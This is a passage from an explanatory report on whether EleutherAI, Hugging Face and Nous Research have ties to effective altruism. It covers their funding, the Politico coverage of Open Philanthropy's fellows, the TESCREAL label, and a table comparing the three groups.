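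It is also hard to say who counts as a rationalist. The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* calls the community's borders "blurry" and notes that people who diverge from its typical beliefs often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist". Many of EleutherAI's early members would probably fit one of these looser labels. But the labels cover people with such different opinions that they are little guide to someone's views on open weights.

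EleutherAI has also changed how it describes itself. An early version of its website called it "a grassroots collection of researchers working to open source AI research" and presented its copy of GPT-3 as the main project. A later description of the group put alignment ahead of scaling and open-source research. EleutherAI now lists open-source AI first, then science, then safety. People's ideas of the group may therefore depend on when they first heard of it.

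Shared terms such as "aligned" and "safety" can hide disagreements. Nous Research calls a model "neutrally aligned" if users can choose its values. MIRI worries about whether anyone can align a superintelligence at all, and would still be troubled by a model that obeyed every user. Hugging Face's main safety concern in 2024 was non-consensual intimate imagery, while MIRI's is human extinction.

Hugging Face's researchers mostly discuss AI in terms of power and participation. The company's list of work by its society team features a November 2025 study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The study found that American companies were losing their dominance on the platform to Chinese firms and smaller developers, and that developers were becoming less transparent about their models. Someone who knew Hugging Face only from such work probably wouldn't mistake it for an effective altruist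 group.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

EleutherAI also has a direct financial tie to EA. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability and hire researchers to help her. It recommended the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

The grant averages about $660,000 a year. EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025, so the grant would have covered more than a fifth of it. For a small institute, that share is large enough to raise a fair question about the funder's influence.

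Belrose argued publicly against AI doom even though the grant came from a programme on the dangers of advanced AI, which is good evidence that the money did not buy agreement. A funder can still influence an organisation without changing anyone's opinions, by choosing which research to pay for. EleutherAI might have done less interpretability work without the grant. But it was already doing such work, and Biderman recalled that the application was easy because Open Philanthropy found several of EleutherAI's recent projects interesting. She added that some Open Philanthropy staff were surprised that the two organisations had interests in common.

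According to one of its managers, the Long-Term Future Fund, another EA funder, had rejected a funding request from Leahy because EleutherAI's work seemed to be mostly capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. The fund told him it would be interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy's later grant similarly supported interpretability rather than new language models.

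EleutherAI's other supporters have quite different interests. In January 2021, it announced that CoreWeave would provide the GPUs for its attempt to replicate GPT-3. Stability AI, Hugging Face and Omidyar Network later gave money, and LittleSis lists a US Department of Energy grant of supercomputer time. One grant does not make EleutherAI an EA organisation, just as this other support does not make it part of a cloud company or the American government.

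Hugging Face has raised its money from venture capitalists and chipmakers. Nous has relied heavily on cryptocurrency investors, but cryptocurrency money has also funded the other side of the debate. Globaia's digest of a 2024 paper that criticises EA and related movements lists Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, as a top donor to MIRI. Sam Bankman-Fried, once the best-known EA donor, made his fortune from a cryptocurrency exchange and was later convicted of fraud.

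### Press coverage of EA in Washington

The idea of an organised EA campaign became more prominent in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing officials to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, which might crowd out other concerns and help the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the network.

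Deborah Raji, an AI researcher whom Politico interviewed, made the argument that matters most to open developers. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, she thought Open Philanthropy was pushing for AI development licences whose requirements only a few companies would be able to meet. Jeremy Howard had made much the same objection to licensing that year.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the fellowship. Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. Levine also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. This answers the charge of direct control, but the staff of a programme that depends on one donor may still choose people and subjects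 the donor likes.

Other outlets used stronger language. Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter four days later, described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence" in Washington. The spending was not entirely secret, since the foundation publishes its grants on its website, but a fellow's colleagues might not have known who was paying. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later noted that Horizon's fellows had sometimes worked on policies that effective altruists cared about, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China.

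Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, said that protecting the weights of its Claude model was his first priority. A VentureBeat reporter found that Clinton and two RAND Corporation researchers who shared his concern about theft all had close ties to EA. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

These ties help explain why people suspect EA of opposing open weights. But Clinton was trying to stop thieves from taking a model that Anthropic had chosen not to publish. A company can protect its own weights without wanting to stop others from publishing theirs. Critics of EA protect their weights too. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, rejected the idea that language models threaten human existence, and said that Cohere guarded its weights because losing them would hurt its business. AI21 Labs, whose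 co-founder Yoav Shoham said it was not part of the EA movement, kept its weights as a trade secret.

VentureBeat's interviewees disagreed about how much EA influence mattered. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, found neither EA nor e/acc "particularly helpful" for dealing with the problems AI already causes. Mark Beall, who used to lead AI policy at the US Defense Department, said officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived, and denied that effective altruists had duped them. Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, worried that talk of the end of the world makes every other risk seem insignificant, but he didn't think the push to secure weights came from purely cynical business motives.

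The coverage gives good evidence that EA money paid for people and research in AI policy. Some of that research supported restrictions on open weights, which had been 1a3orn's complaint about the papers on biological risk. The coverage does not show a campaign whose main aim was to end open weights.

### The TESCREAL label

Some critics use one label for people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they did so while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the site. The acronym combines seven belief systems:

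- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits.
- Extropianism and cosmism look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence.
- Rationalism and effective altruism are the movements already described.
- Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

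In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres sought to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they traced the seven belief systems to transhumanism, which eugenicists developed in the twentieth century. They found that the communities overlapped and expected AI to bring either utopia or doom, and that discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, were widespread among them. In their account, billionaires who held these beliefs then funded much of the work on AGI.

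Gebru and Torres also objected on practical grounds. They argued that engineers test a product by checking whether it does its job safely, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Such systems also need so much training data that their developers rarely document it well. They also argued that companies that warn of extinction can call themselves safety organisations and avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do. They wanted researchers to build systems with clearly defined purposes instead.

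A reader can accept the practical objection without accepting the history. Mitchell and her colleagues at Hugging Face, for example, have called for limits on autonomous agents without any argument about eugenics. The history also can't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a belief with an ugly origin can still be true. The paper is strongest when it explains why certain people and donors care so much about AGI.

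Ozy Brennan agreed in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label identifies something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. But both assume that AI is among the most important technologies for the future and that human intelligence is not unique. An outsider might miss these shared assumptions if nobody pointed them out.

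Brennan mainly criticised Torres for treating everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. Torres has since said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. Supporters of the label point out that some influential people, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold most of the beliefs it covers. Both points seem right, so the label is more useful for describing particular people than for sorting organisations.

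The TESCREAL label is especially unhelpful for predicting what someone thinks about open weights. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres as saying that EA and e/acc have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Their visions may be that similar, but MIRI wants to stop developers from training powerful models, while Andreessen's firm campaigns for open ones. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That puts Torres, who helped invent the label, closer to Yudkowsky on policy than to EleutherAI, Hugging Face or Nous.

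Globaia's digest of the people and organisations in Gebru and Torres's paper includes MIRI, LessWrong and Open Philanthropy, but not EleutherAI, Hugging Face or Nous Research. In a 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru accused EA of driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She also criticised an open developer, Stability AI, which published its image models and later funded EleutherAI, for taking artists' work without consent. She did not call Stability an EA organisation, but the essay's title might lead a hasty reader to think she had.

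### Ties compared across the three groups

The table applies the same tests to each group. "None known" means the main accounts of the group mention no such tie, though one may exist.

| | EleutherAI | Hugging Face | Nous Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Founders left for alignment research at Conjecture and OpenAI | Mitchell has written with Gebru, a critic of EA; Ghosh has written with researchers at safety organisations | None known with rationalists or EA |
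| Money | Open Philanthropy grant; also AI and computing companies, Omidyar Network and public computing time | Venture capital and chipmakers; no EA funding known | Cryptocurrency and technology investors; no EA funding known |
| Forums | Staff and volunteers post on LessWrong | None known | None known |
| Stated beliefs | Official aim of reducing existential risk, though Belrose thinks takeover unlikely | Concentrated power and present harms matter most | Control by a small elite is a bigger danger than rogue AI |
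| Policy demands | Duties that open developers can meet; no "premature restrictions" on open weights | Transparency, graded access and rules on use; no "premature restrictions" | No restrictions on open models |

EleutherAI has ties to the safety movement through its people, funding and forums, and through its work with FAR.AI. Linking it to EA therefore has some basis, but it is a mistake to assume that EleutherAI shares the policies of MIRI or PauseAI.

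The case for linking Hugging Face to EA is much weaker. Hugging Face's Margaret Mitchell and Gebru co-wrote both the paper that introduced model cards and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the company's emphasis on documentation and present harms is close to what EA's critics want. Its connections to EA are mostly indirect. For example, it and Open Philanthropy both funded EleutherAI, but that doesn't show that they agree on anything else.

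Nous is the hardest to judge. Published accounts of its founders describe their work with open models and cryptocurrency, and mention no link to writers on LessWrong. But those accounts mainly cover the company's products and funding, so they might have left one out.

Nous is the closest of the three to accelerationism. Its warning that regulation might prevent a cure for cancer resembles Andreessen's argument that delay causes deaths, and it opposes restrictions on open models in general. But it is concerned mostly with who controls AI, and less with how fast AI improves.

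The accelerationist label is a poor fit for EleutherAI, which aims to reduce existential risk, and for Hugging Face, where ethics researchers oppose fully autonomous agents. Accelerationists also might not care much about openness, since someone who only wanted faster progress could support a closed company with enough chips and money to build the next model first.
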